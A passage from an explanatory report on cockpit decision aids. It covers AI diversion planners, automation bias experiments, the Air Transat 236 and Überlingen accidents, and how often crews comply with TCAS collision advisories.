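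Several crews headed for a 13,000-foot runway at Colorado Springs, which the planner had ranked low because of blowing snow, one-mile visibility and a strong crosswind. Almost all of them lost control and crashed. Crews who took the top-ranked option, a 7,000-foot runway with good visibility and a strong headwind, generally succeeded. The runway-length rule explains why, since a headwind lowers the aircraft's ground speed, so it needs less runway.

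This is some of the best evidence that a ranking can be better than a crew's own preference, but it comes from few runs. The pilots also learned the airports and the damage, although the researchers varied the order of the scenarios between crews. The pilots grew tired too, and crashed in some of the easier scenarios on the second afternoon.

The runs also showed that the planner gave too little weight to crosswind when the rudder was damaged and to the danger of tyres bursting at high speed. The researchers wished they had first asked pilots to fly many approaches with different damage, without having to choose an airport, and used the results to set the risk values before testing the planner's advice.

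### Learning the choice from pilots

Developers can train a model on examples instead of choosing weights by hand. *HARVIS* (Bejarano, Rodríguez Vázquez and colleagues, 2022) used deep learning on data from previous flights and airport weather reports to calculate new routes for landing. Eight professional pilots tried the assistant in an A320 simulator and liked the idea, but the interface needed more work before it could reduce their workload. Past flights are also limited as training data because nearly all of them involved aircraft that were working normally.

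According to Paul and colleagues, pilots who gave feedback on HARVIS wanted to know more about how it reached its suggestions. A neural network's suggestions are difficult to explain because its calculations are spread over thousands of numbers. Djartov, Papenfuß and Wies therefore tried a learning classifier system on the airport problem. The system builds a set of IF–THEN rules, tests them on examples, and keeps and varies the ones that predict well.

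*Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* (Quintero Guzman, Suchan and Djartov, 2026) compares two classifier systems with a neural network. Each model received seven numbers for each of three airports and had to pick one airport. One classifier system used rules with a lower and upper limit for every number, such as a crosswind between 0 and 10 knots. A pilot can read these rules directly. The other used ellipsoids, in which the limit on one number depends on the others, so a rule might accept more crosswind if the stop margin is larger. These rules are more flexible but harder to read.

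The ellipsoid rules matched the expected answer in 86.34% of test cases, the neural network in 82.20% and the simple limits in 78.33%. The simple limits were the easiest rules for pilots to read but the least accurate. They also did worse when the expected answer was the third airport in the input (76%) than when it was the first (84%), although the order should not matter.

### Where the right answers came from

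The expected answers behind the model's 86% accuracy started with an online survey in which 46 A320-qualified pilots ranked three airports in each of 12 scenarios. Quintero Guzman and colleagues turned the rankings into a score for each airport, giving first places the most weight. The 86% figure does not mean that the model agreed with pilots in 86% of emergencies.

Twelve scenarios are too few to train a model, so the researchers recombined the survey's airports into 7,140 scenarios, which is the number of ways to choose three airports from 36. A formula, rather than pilots, scored the airports in these new scenarios. It matched each scenario to the most similar one in the survey and calculated the scores from the pilots' votes there. The researchers then trained the model to reproduce the formula's results.

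The researchers then randomly divided the 7,140 scenarios into training and test sets. Each airport appears in 595 scenarios, so the models had almost certainly seen every test airport during training. The results show which model best learned the formula. To test how well that model predicts pilots' choices, researchers would need new airports and new rankings by pilots who had not taken part in the survey.

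The survey also left out what makes an emergency diversion difficult. The A320 in every scenario was fully working, and the pilots did not know why they had to divert. The model therefore cannot learn that a jammed rudder makes crosswind more important, or that a sick passenger needs a hospital. The mode-based weights of Niermann and colleagues at least differ between those problems, although people chose the weights by judgement.

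Most diversions have no single right answer, and better data would not change that. In a study from *DLR project NICo* (Schmitz and Buch, 2026), 11 pilots worked through two system failures without time pressure and still differed in how they reached a decision. One captain may accept a shorter runway to land sooner, while another prefers to fly further to an airport with maintenance, and both can be reasonable. A model trained on the most popular choice will treat the less common choice as wrong, and it will learn any mistake that most pilots share. At Colorado Springs, for example, it could have learned to prefer the long runway.

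Researchers can measure decision quality without naming one best airport. They can count how often crews choose an airport that is outside the aircraft's limits or worse than another on every important criterion. They can also have the crew fly the approach and see whether the aircraft lands safely.

### What DLR's trials measured

DLR's published trials have mostly measured whether pilots like its tools. In the NICo trial, seven crews of two flew a full-motion A320 simulator. Shortly after take-off, the flaps jammed between two positions while retracting. This increased fuel consumption and landing distance, and bad weather at several airports made the choice of airport harder. Each pilot had the application on a separate tablet, and the tablets did not share settings, so the two pilots could compare different weightings but could also discuss different rankings without realising it.

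All 14 pilots found the application's pages intuitive. Eleven said the application had helped them decide faster (DLR, 2025), but González Cabeza and colleagues report no decision times or measures of decision quality.

The researchers measured workload with a standard NASA questionnaire. The 12 pilots who completed it gave an average score of 7.41 on a scale from 0 to 100, which is very low. The researchers took this as a sign that the application lowers workload, but no crew flew the scenario without it. The fault was not urgent, so the pilots might have rated their workload as low even without the application. The score does show that using the tablet was not a burden in this scenario.

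DLR designed its Intelligent Pilot Advisory System after interviewing airline pilots, and the system's first use is also airport selection. In *Navigating Decisions in the Cockpit*, Djartov and Würfel (2025) report that pilots found the system helpful and liked how it collected information, analysed more options and structured their decisions. The researchers plan studies with more pilots.

In *Mayday, Mayday!*, Troyer, Hagl and Jakobi studied pilots' workload with the system. Eight pilots dealt with emergencies in a basic simulator while the researchers recorded their heart rate variability, the small changes in time between heartbeats, and their own workload ratings. Heart rate variability is useful because pilots can't adjust it to please the researchers. But it also responds to movement, speech and ordinary excitement, and with eight people only a large effect would stand out. DLR's *AI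 opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026), published as the four-year project behind the system ended, still describes the system as a demonstrator.

### Hawkeye

Hawkeye is the closest of DLR's systems to airline use. It builds on the assistant that Niermann and colleagues developed in workshops with 18 airline pilots. They write that pilots' mental load fell significantly in simulations and early evaluations, but give no figures.

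The project runs from 2025 to 2027. According to DLR's *Hawkeye*, pilots will fly several scenarios in a simulator with and without the application, a comparison the NICo trial lacked. DLR then plans to have pilots use it in the cockpit on long-haul flights with European airlines. No results from airline flights seem to have appeared by October 2026.

The airline flights will be a good test of whether the data arrive on time and whether crews find the recommendations sensible on an ordinary day, but they will provide much less evidence about emergencies. Niermann and colleagues cite estimates that 0.2% to 0.3% of flights divert, so 1,000 trial flights would include about two or three diversions, some of them for routine reasons such as bad weather at the destination. Evidence on how crews use Hawkeye after a serious failure will have to come mainly from the simulator.

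## Why pilots follow wrong advice

A diversion tool that ranks the wrong airport first does harm only if the crew flies there. Crews catch some such mistakes, but the two pilots at Telluride who asked about their flaps accepted a wrong answer and crashed. One explanation is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's cue instead of searching for information oneself.

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) describes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. In a commission error, the pilot acts on a wrong cue, for example by shutting down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning, without checking the engine's other readings. In an omission error, the pilot misses a problem because no cue appeared. For example, the crew may not notice that fuel is draining away if no message appears and nobody looks at the gauge.

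Automation bias is only one possible reason for overreliance. A pilot can also check wrong advice carefully and still accept it, because the information was poor or because nobody taught them what to look for. Designers need to know whether the pilot checked the advice, because better information or training can help pilots who misjudge it, but those who don't check also need a reason to do so.

### Errors with and without an aid

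To show that an aid causes mistakes rather than just failing to prevent them, researchers have to compare people who have it with people who don't. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave an automated aid to half of 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). The students who relied on the flight instruments alone responded to changes far more often, probably because nothing else would alert them.

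Airline pilots have much more practice at scanning instruments, so the gap may be smaller for them, but they make these errors too. In the 1998 study, pilots used to cockpits with computer displays flew simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. Mosier and colleagues varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance, which made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other cues and made fewer errors.

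The researchers found that second result only when they went back through the data, so it can't show that feeling accountable caused the checking. Careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The first result is more useful to anyone designing an advisory system, because it suggests that telling pilots they are responsible for the decision may do little to make them check the advice.

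The pilots also tended to "remember" signs they expected to see but that had not been there. Someone who believes an engine is on fire expects other readings to confirm it, and may later be sure that they did. This makes interviewing pilots afterwards a less reliable way to study advisory systems, because a pilot can sincerely report having checked the advice against evidence that never existed. Recordings of where pilots looked and what they selected, such as the eye tracking in DLR's 2025 simulator study, are better evidence.

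Researchers had similar worries earlier about electronic checklists. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, used a simulated engine shutdown to study how checklists affect decisions. They warned that a system that tracks skipped items may solve some problems but create others. One danger is that the checklist makes a wrong decision easier to carry out. A pilot who has picked the wrong engine gets the same orderly steps as one who has picked the right engine. The software can confirm that the pilot has moved a switch, but not that moving it was a good idea.

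### Whether a second pilot helps

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether cross-checking by a second crew member protects against automation bias. It compared two-person crews with people working alone, under different instructions. The crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss a problem that the automation had failed to report, and to follow an automated instruction that contradicted other information.

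This result is discouraging for cockpits, although the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. A likely reason for the result is that both pilots depend on the same source. If both see the same message, or both see no message, the second pilot's agreement adds little. A second opinion is worth more if the pilot forms it before hearing the first, or bases it on different instruments.

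Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A pilot who sees a message may remember the training and check other readings before acting, but nothing prompts that check when no message appears. To avoid omission errors, pilots would need to look at the fuel and engine readings at regular intervals even when nothing seemed wrong, and busy crews easily neglect such checks.

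### Thirty pilots and a bad route

These experiments show that people follow wrong cues, but reveal less about how they reason when they do. Layton, Smith and McCoy asked 30 airline pilots to think aloud while planning routes around bad weather (*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, 1994). The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying.

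The researchers randomly assigned 10 pilots to each of three versions of a planning program. In the first, pilots drew their own route on a map by selecting navigation points, and the computer calculated the fuel and arrival time. The second version added a search tool that found the shortest route within limits the pilot set on turbulence and rain. The third had both features, and the computer also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one.

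All the pilots worked through the same four cases in the same order. In Case 3, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the researchers deliberately included a poor suggestion. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, so it proposed an eastern route through a gap between two severe thunderstorms. Summer storms in Texas change quickly, and these two could easily have merged, so a western route was better.

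The table shows how many of the 10 pilots in each group chose the computer's route or, in Cases 2 and 4, a route on the same side of the storm.

| Case | Quality of the computer's route | Drew their own | Could ask for a route | Received one automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasonable, but close to the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | Best available | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | Poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | Slightly shorter, with some risk | 5 | 5 | 7 |

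In Case 2, the advice helped. Four of the pilots who drew their own routes went south of the storm into a headwind, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had never looked at the winds. Removing the computer's suggestions would therefore have prevented some errors and caused others.

Researchers who ask whether bad advice misleads professionals most often need the result from Case 3, but it comes from few pilots. Layton and colleagues don't report a significance test for the difference between four pilots in 10 and one in 10. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about 30% of experiments. The evidence from Case 1 is much stronger. Nearly all the pilots who could get a route from the computer in that case took it, while most of those who drew their own stayed further from the storm. Chance would produce such a difference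 in fewer than 1 in 200 experiments.

The pilots' comments as they worked show that those who received the poor suggestion didn't accept it blindly. Nine of the 10 worked out routes on both sides of the weather, compared with five of those who drew their own routes. Several rejected the western route because moderate turbulence was forecast at some altitudes near its end. They then settled on the eastern route without examining it as critically. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer the western route to the one he had selected.

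One pilot chose the same bad route without a suggestion. He picked navigation points one at a time, avoiding the nearest storm each time, and never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole. He too said afterwards that the western route was clearly better. Layton and colleagues therefore considered "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. They thought the program's design affected which parts of the problem the pilots examined.

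### Why a suggestion is hard to reject

The most common explanation for automation bias is that it saves effort. Skitka and her co-authors say that people generally tend to take the path of least mental effort, and that an automated aid can encourage this. Case 1 fits this explanation. All 10 pilots who drew their own routes looked at the map of available airways, but only five of the 10 who received an automatic suggestion did. Case 3 is harder to explain this way, because the pilots with the automatic suggestion explored more routes than the others and still chose the poor one more often.

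A better explanation for both cases is that pilots reasoned backward from the suggested route. A pilot who is given a route starts from it and looks for a reason to reject it, instead of starting from the weather and building a route. In Case 1, pilots who drew their own route had to decide where to turn after passing the storm. They zoomed in on the map at that point, saw how close the storm would be, and began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 looked at it on the national map, where it seemed fine.

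The researchers made the same mistake. They chose Case 3 to test whether pilots would allow for an uncertain forecast, but didn't realise beforehand that Case 1 also tested this. They too saw a plausible route and did not look closely at where it passed the storm.

The pilots had about 90 minutes for the four cases and no simulated emergency, so people can accept a poor suggestion without being rushed. Time pressure should make these problems worse by leaving less time to check, but none of these experiments compared hurried pilots with unhurried ones. Time pressure may matter more after the first decision, when a crew that has acted on a wrong cue has no time to reconsider.

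Trust built by earlier good advice is another plausible cause, though this experiment can't confirm it. The pilots received reasonable suggestions in Cases 1 and 2 before the poor one in Case 3, so they had some reason to trust the computer. Because every pilot had the cases in the same order, it's unclear whether they would have been more suspicious if the poor suggestion had come first. Any effect of this trust was limited, since six of the 10 pilots rejected the poor suggestion. A better test would give one group months of good advice and another group mixed advice, then give both the same wrong recommendation.

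### Air Transat 236

Several of the causes that experiments can isolate usually combine in a real emergency. On 24 August 2001, an Airbus A330 flying from Toronto to Lisbon with 306 people on board ran out of fuel over the Atlantic. The official account is *All Engines-out Landing Due to Fuel Exhaustion* (2004), by Portugal's accident investigation department, GPIAA.

A week earlier, mechanics had replaced the right engine and fitted parts that did not match. A hydraulic line pressed against a fuel tube, which broke at 04:38. The crew checked the fuel 20 minutes later, as procedures required, and it was within 1% of the planned amount. They then noticed strange oil readings on the right engine. Fuel and oil passed through the same heat exchanger, and the leak was large enough to affect it. No manual described that combination of readings, so the pilots spent time looking for an explanation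 and radioed their maintenance centre.

Meanwhile, the automatic fuel system moved 3.2 tonnes of fuel from a tank in the tail to the right wing. This concealed the leak by keeping the wings closer to balance, and it delayed any message to the crew. GPIAA gives the delay as about 15 minutes in one part of its report and 25 in another.

An advisory finally appeared at 05:33, when 6.65 tonnes of fuel had leaked out. It led the crew to the fuel page, which showed much less fuel in the right wing than in the left. At 05:36, the captain corrected the imbalance from memory by opening a valve between the two sides and switching off the right wing's pumps. Fuel from the left wing now fed both engines and escaped through the leak. The left wing lost about 18.9 tonnes an hour, compared with the 2.6 tonnes one engine would normally burn.

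Just after opening the valve, the pilots saw that they had far less fuel than planned. They checked their paperwork and the engine readings but found no explanation. At 05:45, they turned towards Lajes, an airport in the Azores, and at 05:54 the captain switched to feeding both engines from the right wing, in case that side was leaking. The right engine stopped at 06:13 and the left at 06:26, about 65 nautical miles from Lajes. The captain glided the aircraft to the runway and everyone survived.

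Opening the valve to correct the fuel imbalance was worse than leaving it closed. GPIAA calculated that if the crew had diverted without opening it, they would have landed with about 3.9 tonnes of fuel in the left wing and the left engine still running.

### How much of the accident was automation bias

The advisory was correct, because the fuel was unbalanced. It included no instruction to open the valve, and under the operating manual an advisory required only monitoring. The pilots matched a real symptom to a procedure they knew, but the symptom had a more dangerous cause. So this was not a simple commission error, in which a crew obeys a false message.

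The case for automation bias rests more on a warning the system didn't give. GPIAA notes that A330 pilots learned to trust the alerting system to report anything that could seriously affect safety. The system did not monitor for fuel leaks, and the crew took the absence of a warning as evidence that there was no leak, which is close to an omission error.

The crew's failure to notice the problem in the 55 minutes before the advisory is weaker evidence of automation bias. The screen showed the fuel quantity, but the number fell gradually, and no procedure required another check during that time. GPIAA thought it highly unlikely that the crew would have noticed the problem then. An attentive crew without automation bias might well have missed it too.

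The pilots had taken too much reassurance from a missing warning, but within the same hour they trusted the computers too little. They decided that a computer fault was producing the low fuel readings, which were correct, and still thought so after the right engine stopped. The captain asked the cabin crew to look for a leak, and when they saw nothing, the pilots took this as evidence against a leak, although it was dark outside. GPIAA attributes this to confirmation bias, in which people accept evidence that fits their explanation and doubt evidence that doesn't.

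Training explains much of the first mistake. Neither pilot had practised handling a fuel leak or experienced one in flight, and few airlines, if any, trained for them. Crews did see small fuel imbalances during simulated engine failures, where correcting them was a minor routine task or wasn't needed. This made the procedure seem harmless and familiar enough to do from memory.

The checklist was also poorly designed. The imbalance procedure in the quick reference handbook cautioned pilots to use the fuel leak procedure instead if they suspected a leak. But the caution was not prominent, and the signs of a leak were listed in the leak procedure. Neither procedure appeared automatically on the alerting system's screen.

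A similar incident in 1997 suggests that the problem was not unique to this crew. An Air France A320 was leaking fuel, and its pilots also responded to the imbalance by feeding fuel across from the fuller wing. One engine stopped before they landed. Airbus then added the fuel leak checklist, and the imbalance checklist with its caution. It did not add a leak warning to the A330 or leak training to the A330 course. The main safeguard was therefore the caution, which pilots would see only if they stopped to read a procedure they thought they knew.

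Automation bias is therefore probably the smaller part of the explanation. Training and checklist design better explain the decision to open the valve, and trust in the alerting system helps explain why the pilots didn't look further first. Time pressure doesn't explain that decision well, since the advisory required no immediate action. It better explains what followed, because the pilots had little time to reconsider the decision while they were preparing to divert and talking to the maintenance centre.

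Simple arithmetic could have identified the leak. Airline procedures already asked crews to compare the fuel on board with the fuel used when they passed navigation points:

missing fuel = fuel at departure − fuel used by the engines − fuel on board

The answer should be close to zero, but it was 6.65 tonnes when the advisory appeared. In 1997, the crew of a Virgin A340 made this comparison, also compared the two wings, and correctly concluded that they had a leak. Software could do the calculation continuously without AI.

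An adviser that only matched the fuel imbalance to the imbalance procedure would have repeated the Air Transat crew's mistake. If it had found the leak, it would have had trouble persuading the pilots, because its calculation would have depended on fuel gauges they believed were faulty. It might have needed to cite independent evidence, such as the strange oil readings, and explain how a leak could have caused them.

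### Whether pilots lose the skill to diagnose

People get worse at things they stop doing, so regular use of an adviser could leave pilots less able to diagnose a failure without it. They would then also be worse at spotting wrong advice, which requires the same knowledge. This argument is reasonable, but the experiments on automation bias don't test it.

Studies of pilots following wrong advice measured mistakes made while an aid was present, mostly within a single session. The pilots in Layton and colleagues' study, for example, spent about three hours with the program, including training. To measure whether relying on an adviser erodes pilots' skill, researchers would have to let pilots use one for months, then take it away and test how well they diagnosed failures on their own. They would also need a similar group of pilots who had never had the adviser, because skills can fade for other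 reasons.

The results give some reason to doubt that lost skill caused the errors seen so far. The students with an automated aid did worse than those without one, although they hadn't spent years depending on it. At least two of Layton and colleagues' pilots chose the eastern route and then said they preferred the western one. They still had the knowledge to judge the routes but had not used it when choosing, so refresher training in weather would not have helped them much.

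The loss of skill is also likely to differ between tasks. Most pilots rarely or never diagnose a serious fuel leak, so an adviser can't take away much practice at it. The Air Transat captain had 16,800 flying hours and had never seen one. Pilots are more likely to lose skill at everyday judgements, such as comparing fuel with the plan or deciding which side of a storm to pass, because they make these often and an assistant for all phases of flight would take over part of the work. A pilot who no longer compared fuel with the plan on ordinary flights would have less practice at the check that could have revealed the Air Transat leak.

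Pilots can also be good at flying but poor at diagnosing faults, or the reverse, so skill at one is weak evidence of skill at the other. The Air Transat captain had never trained to glide an airliner, though he had made approaches without power in other aircraft. He landed the A330 at night with few instruments, after he and the first officer had spent nearly an hour failing to work out why the fuel was disappearing. A study that measured only how well pilots fly when the automation fails would miss diagnostic skill, which matters most for judging advice.

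Airlines could collect some of this evidence during the simulator sessions that pilots already attend. An instructor could switch off the adviser for one failure and record how long the crew took to diagnose it, which readings they checked and whether their diagnosis was correct. If airlines ran this test before introducing an adviser and every year afterwards, they could see whether crews were getting worse at diagnosis.

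## Why pilots disregard correct warnings

The crew of Air Transat flight 236 saw correct fuel readings and decided that a computer fault was causing them. The pilots could only judge how likely the readings were to be right, although such underreliance looks careless once everyone knows that they were. When an emergency is rare, most alerts about it may be false even if the equipment is very accurate.

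### How an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time

Bayes' formula gives the chance that an alert is true:

chance that the alert is true = (d × p) ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of checks in which the condition is present, d is the share of real cases that the system detects, and f is the share of normal checks that set off a false alarm.

Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 99% of real cases and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal checks. If the condition is present in 1 of 1,000 checks, then 100,000 checks will include 100 real cases and produce 99 true alerts. The 99,900 normal checks will produce 999 false alarms, so only about 9% of the 1,098 alerts will be true.

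Better detection hardly helps. Even a detector that caught every real case would be right in only 9.1% of its alerts. Reducing false alarms helps far more:

| False alarms in normal checks | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 91% |

Designers usually reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for an alert, but the system then misses some real cases or catches them later. The crew can also check an alert against a second source. If another instrument is just as accurate, fails for different reasons and agrees with the alert, the chance that the alert is true rises from 9% to 91%. The crew of Qantas flight 32 did something like this when they looked at the engine and hydraulic pages before deciding to believe their messages. In some emergencies, though, there is no time for this check.

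Nuisance alerts count as true in this formula, because the condition is real. But pilots can still learn from them, as they do from false alarms, that nothing bad happens when they don't respond. In a 1995 laboratory experiment by James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton, about nine in ten participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. If pilots behaved like that with the invented detector, they would ignore most of its correct alerts.

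An alert that is probably false can still be worth obeying. If P is the chance that it is true, responding makes sense when

P × harm prevented > (1 − P) × cost of an unnecessary response

If ignoring a real warning does 1,000 times as much harm as responding to a false one, a pilot should respond whenever the probability that the warning is real is above about 1 in 1,000. This is the argument for requiring pilots to respond to some warnings. But pilots see unnecessary responses throughout their careers, and most never experience an accident that a response would have prevented.

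### How an aircraft instructs its crew to climb

The largest record of crews receiving instructions from a machine comes from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large passenger and cargo aircraft carry worldwide. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft to find their distance and altitude, then estimates how soon each will be at its closest:

time to closest approach = distance ÷ closing speed

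Two airliners 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 24 seconds.

TCAS normally begins with a traffic alert, which prepares the pilots and helps them look for the other aircraft. If the danger remains, it issues a resolution advisory, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. Despite its name, a resolution advisory is an instruction to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends. A climb advisory requires a climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute. The software times the advisory assuming that the pilot reacts within five seconds and then pulls up at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity.

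TCAS doesn't take into account the altitude that air traffic control has assigned. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute and is 1,200 feet below another. It would reach the other's altitude in 34 seconds, so TCAS may instruct the crew to level off. The crew already planned to level off 200 feet higher, which would leave a normal and safe separation of 1,000 feet.

Such nuisance alerts are common. Londner and Moss's *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* (2018) cites an analysis of US radar data in which 51% of advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet, the standard gap between traffic flying on instruments and traffic flying by sight. Another 12% came during approaches to parallel runways. Olszta and Olson's *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution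 Advisories* (2011) explains that some aviation organisations have wanted fewer of these advisories. Software that alerted crews later would reduce the number, but it would also give crews less time to avoid a real collision.

### How often crews comply

The newest detailed measurements come from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) uses 12 months of radar data from the busy airspace of western and central Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours and including 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds.

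Crews followed only 38% of the advisories that could be assessed by the strict method in industry guidance, which checks the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory. This method can count a correct response as noncompliant. For example, if an aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute when its crew receives a climb advisory, and the pilot takes the permitted five seconds to react, three seconds remain before the check. The vertical speed can change by about 1,450 feet per minute in that time, so the aircraft is still descending slightly when it is checked.

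Michalski and Drozdowski therefore devised a second method, which compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the speed the pilot could have reached by then. It allows 300 feet per minute for imprecise radar data. By this measure, crews followed 55% of advisories. The table combines the counts for each type.

| Advisory | Number | Followed | Too weak | No response | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
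| Climb | 148 | 30% | 41% | 24% | 3% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 34% | 35% | 23% | 4% | 4% |
| Level off | 759 | 63% | 28% | 4% | under 1% | 5% |
| All | 1,029 | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1% | 4% |

The second method is the fairer measure of what pilots tried to do, and by that standard complete disregard is much less common than the 38% suggests. A weak response still gives less separation than the TCAS advisory was meant to provide. Results were also worst for climb and descend advisories, which require the most from the crew. The radar updated only every four seconds, so the timing of each response is approximate.

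Londner and Moss studied far more encounters, 80,955 in all, recorded near large US airports between 2008 and 2016. They included only first advisories to climb or descend. They counted a crew as complying if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. Only 56% of crews complied, even though this standard was much lower than Eurocontrol's.

Earlier compliance figures are higher. Fortune (2015) reported a Eurocontrol study in which about 25% of pilots failed to take the correct action, rising to 36% for follow-up alarms. An FAA official put US compliance at 65 to 70% in an article by the business aviation association NBAA (2012). The studies counted different advisories and used different definitions, so these figures don't show that pilots are getting worse.

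### What pilots give as their reasons

Radar shows what an aircraft did but not why, so Eurocontrol surveyed pilots in 2017 and received 3,800 responses from 90 countries. *TCAS RA Survey*, a SKYbrary summary, reports an estimate that crews fail to follow about 11% of advisories, close to the 10% in the radar study that drew no response or an opposite one. Pilots who responded too weakly may believe they complied, which would explain much of the difference between what crews report and what radar records.

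The most common reason pilots gave for not following an advisory, in 45% of cases, was that they had seen the other aircraft or were already avoiding it. Another 15% said the advisory ended before they could respond, and 11% said they were close to the ground. Eurocontrol judged that about 38% of the failures to follow an advisory might have had a legitimate reason, such as nearby terrain or a more urgent alert, but it did not count seeing the other aircraft as a legitimate reason.

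There are good reasons for that rule, though pilots may find it excessive. The aircraft they see may not be the one that triggered the advisory, and it is hard to judge another aircraft's height and path by eye. The other crew may also be following an instruction that depends on both crews complying. In November 2011, a Finnair Boeing 757 kept descending despite a climb advisory, while its crew reported having the other aircraft in sight throughout. The other crew had correctly started to descend, and TCAS then had to instruct them to climb instead.

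Pilots have also received mixed guidance. According to NBAA, US guidance in 2012 allowed crews to disregard an advisory once they had definitely identified the other aircraft by sight, but the international standard did not. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, warned in a bulletin that some crews might think their manuals allowed something similar. European rules require crews to respond immediately in all weather unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

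Pilots seeing the other aircraft can't explain every disregarded advisory. It should be hardest to see another aircraft at high altitude, where closing speeds are greater, yet by the strict method, crews followed only 4 of 28 climb advisories above 29,000 feet.

Compliance also depends on the manoeuvre required. In the US data, crews complied with 77% of descend advisories but only 44% of climb advisories. When the advisory reversed the aircraft's current climb or descent, compliance was 29%, against about 71% otherwise, and it fell to 7% when the advisory also came during an approach to parallel runways. Nearly all of those were climb advisories, which would have meant abandoning the landing, often because of an aircraft the pilots could see and expected to be there. Complying would have been disruptive and the danger seemed unlikely. Under the cost formula, those are the two conditions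 in which ignoring an alert makes sense. The pilots would usually have been right, but they were relying on their own estimate of the danger, and TCAS is there for cases in which that estimate is wrong.

An average response rate is misleading because pilots are more likely to respond to warnings in some situations than in others. Londner and Moss simulated nearly four million encounters, once with the same chance of a response every time and once with a chance that depended on the situation. The average chance was the same in both, but the simulation with a uniform chance underestimated the risk of collision.

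Some pilots responded wrongly because they misunderstood the instruction. An older version of TCAS used the spoken instruction "adjust vertical speed", and some pilots adjusted it in the wrong direction. The current version uses "level off" instead. Training also has gaps. In the survey, crews had practised the rarer advisories, such as those that require crossing the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30% of the time. Pilots who had trained with unannounced advisories tended to react better in real flights.

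Automating the response has had mixed results. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), a simulator study, found full compliance in 68% of runs and reported that a training programme was effective. Automatic responses increased full compliance overall, but they greatly reduced the share of time in compliance during advisories to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Airbus offers a function that connects TCAS to the autopilot and the flight director (the guidance symbols on the pilots' displays) to help crews fly the manoeuvre accurately. It also offers one that prevents some nuisance advisories in busy airspace.

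### Überlingen: the controller or the machine

On the night of 1 July 2002, a DHL Boeing 757 and a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 were converging at right angles at the same altitude over southern Germany. The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the 757's crew to descend.

The 757's crew followed their advisory. In the Tupolev, the co-pilot said the system was calling for a climb, but another pilot answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who didn't know about either advisory, repeated his instruction. He also told the crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was ahead to their left, according to Flight International. Both aircraft descended and collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board, according to *Investigation Report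 AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau.

Both TCAS units worked as intended, but the Tupolev's pilots received contradictory instructions from TCAS and the controller, who had a view of the wider traffic. They followed the controller, which was a reasonable mistake under the circumstances. Their operations manual described obeying air traffic control as one of the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional aid. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that BFU also found the international rules ambiguous, which had led national regulators and equipment makers to interpret them differently.

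TCAS measured the distance between the aircraft about once a second and had coordinated their manoeuvres, while the controller worked with slower radar and did not know what TCAS had told the 757's crew to do. Pilots had roughly 36 seconds between the advisory and the collision and could not be expected to work out in that time that TCAS had better information, so they needed a rule in advance.

In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets aviation standards, clarified its procedures to require crews to follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with an instruction from air traffic control. IATA, the airlines' trade association, repeats this rule in its guidance, as does FOCA, the Swiss aviation office, in *Resolution advisories* (2025). Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's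 path. Engineers also revised the software to better reverse an advisory when one aircraft does the opposite of what it should.

The rule has not ended such conflicts. In June 2011, the crew of a Hahn Air business jet over Switzerland received a climb advisory and then a controller's clearance to descend. They descended, against their company's procedures, and passed within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of an airliner. Both pilots were experienced managers at the airline, and investigators could not explain why they descended.

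### Terrain warnings

A terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position, height and path with a stored map of the ground and obstacles. If the aircraft is about to hit something, a voice alert warns the crew and tells them to pull up. Earlier systems mainly measured the height above the ground directly below, so a warning about a steep mountain ahead could come very late. They also produced many unwanted warnings, which gave pilots reason to hesitate.

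Public information about how crews respond to these warnings comes mostly from accident reports. Those reports can show why a crew failed to respond, but they can't show how often crews respond, because a crew that pulls up in time is rarely the subject of a major investigation. There is no public dataset for these warnings comparable to the 80,955 encounters in the TCAS data.

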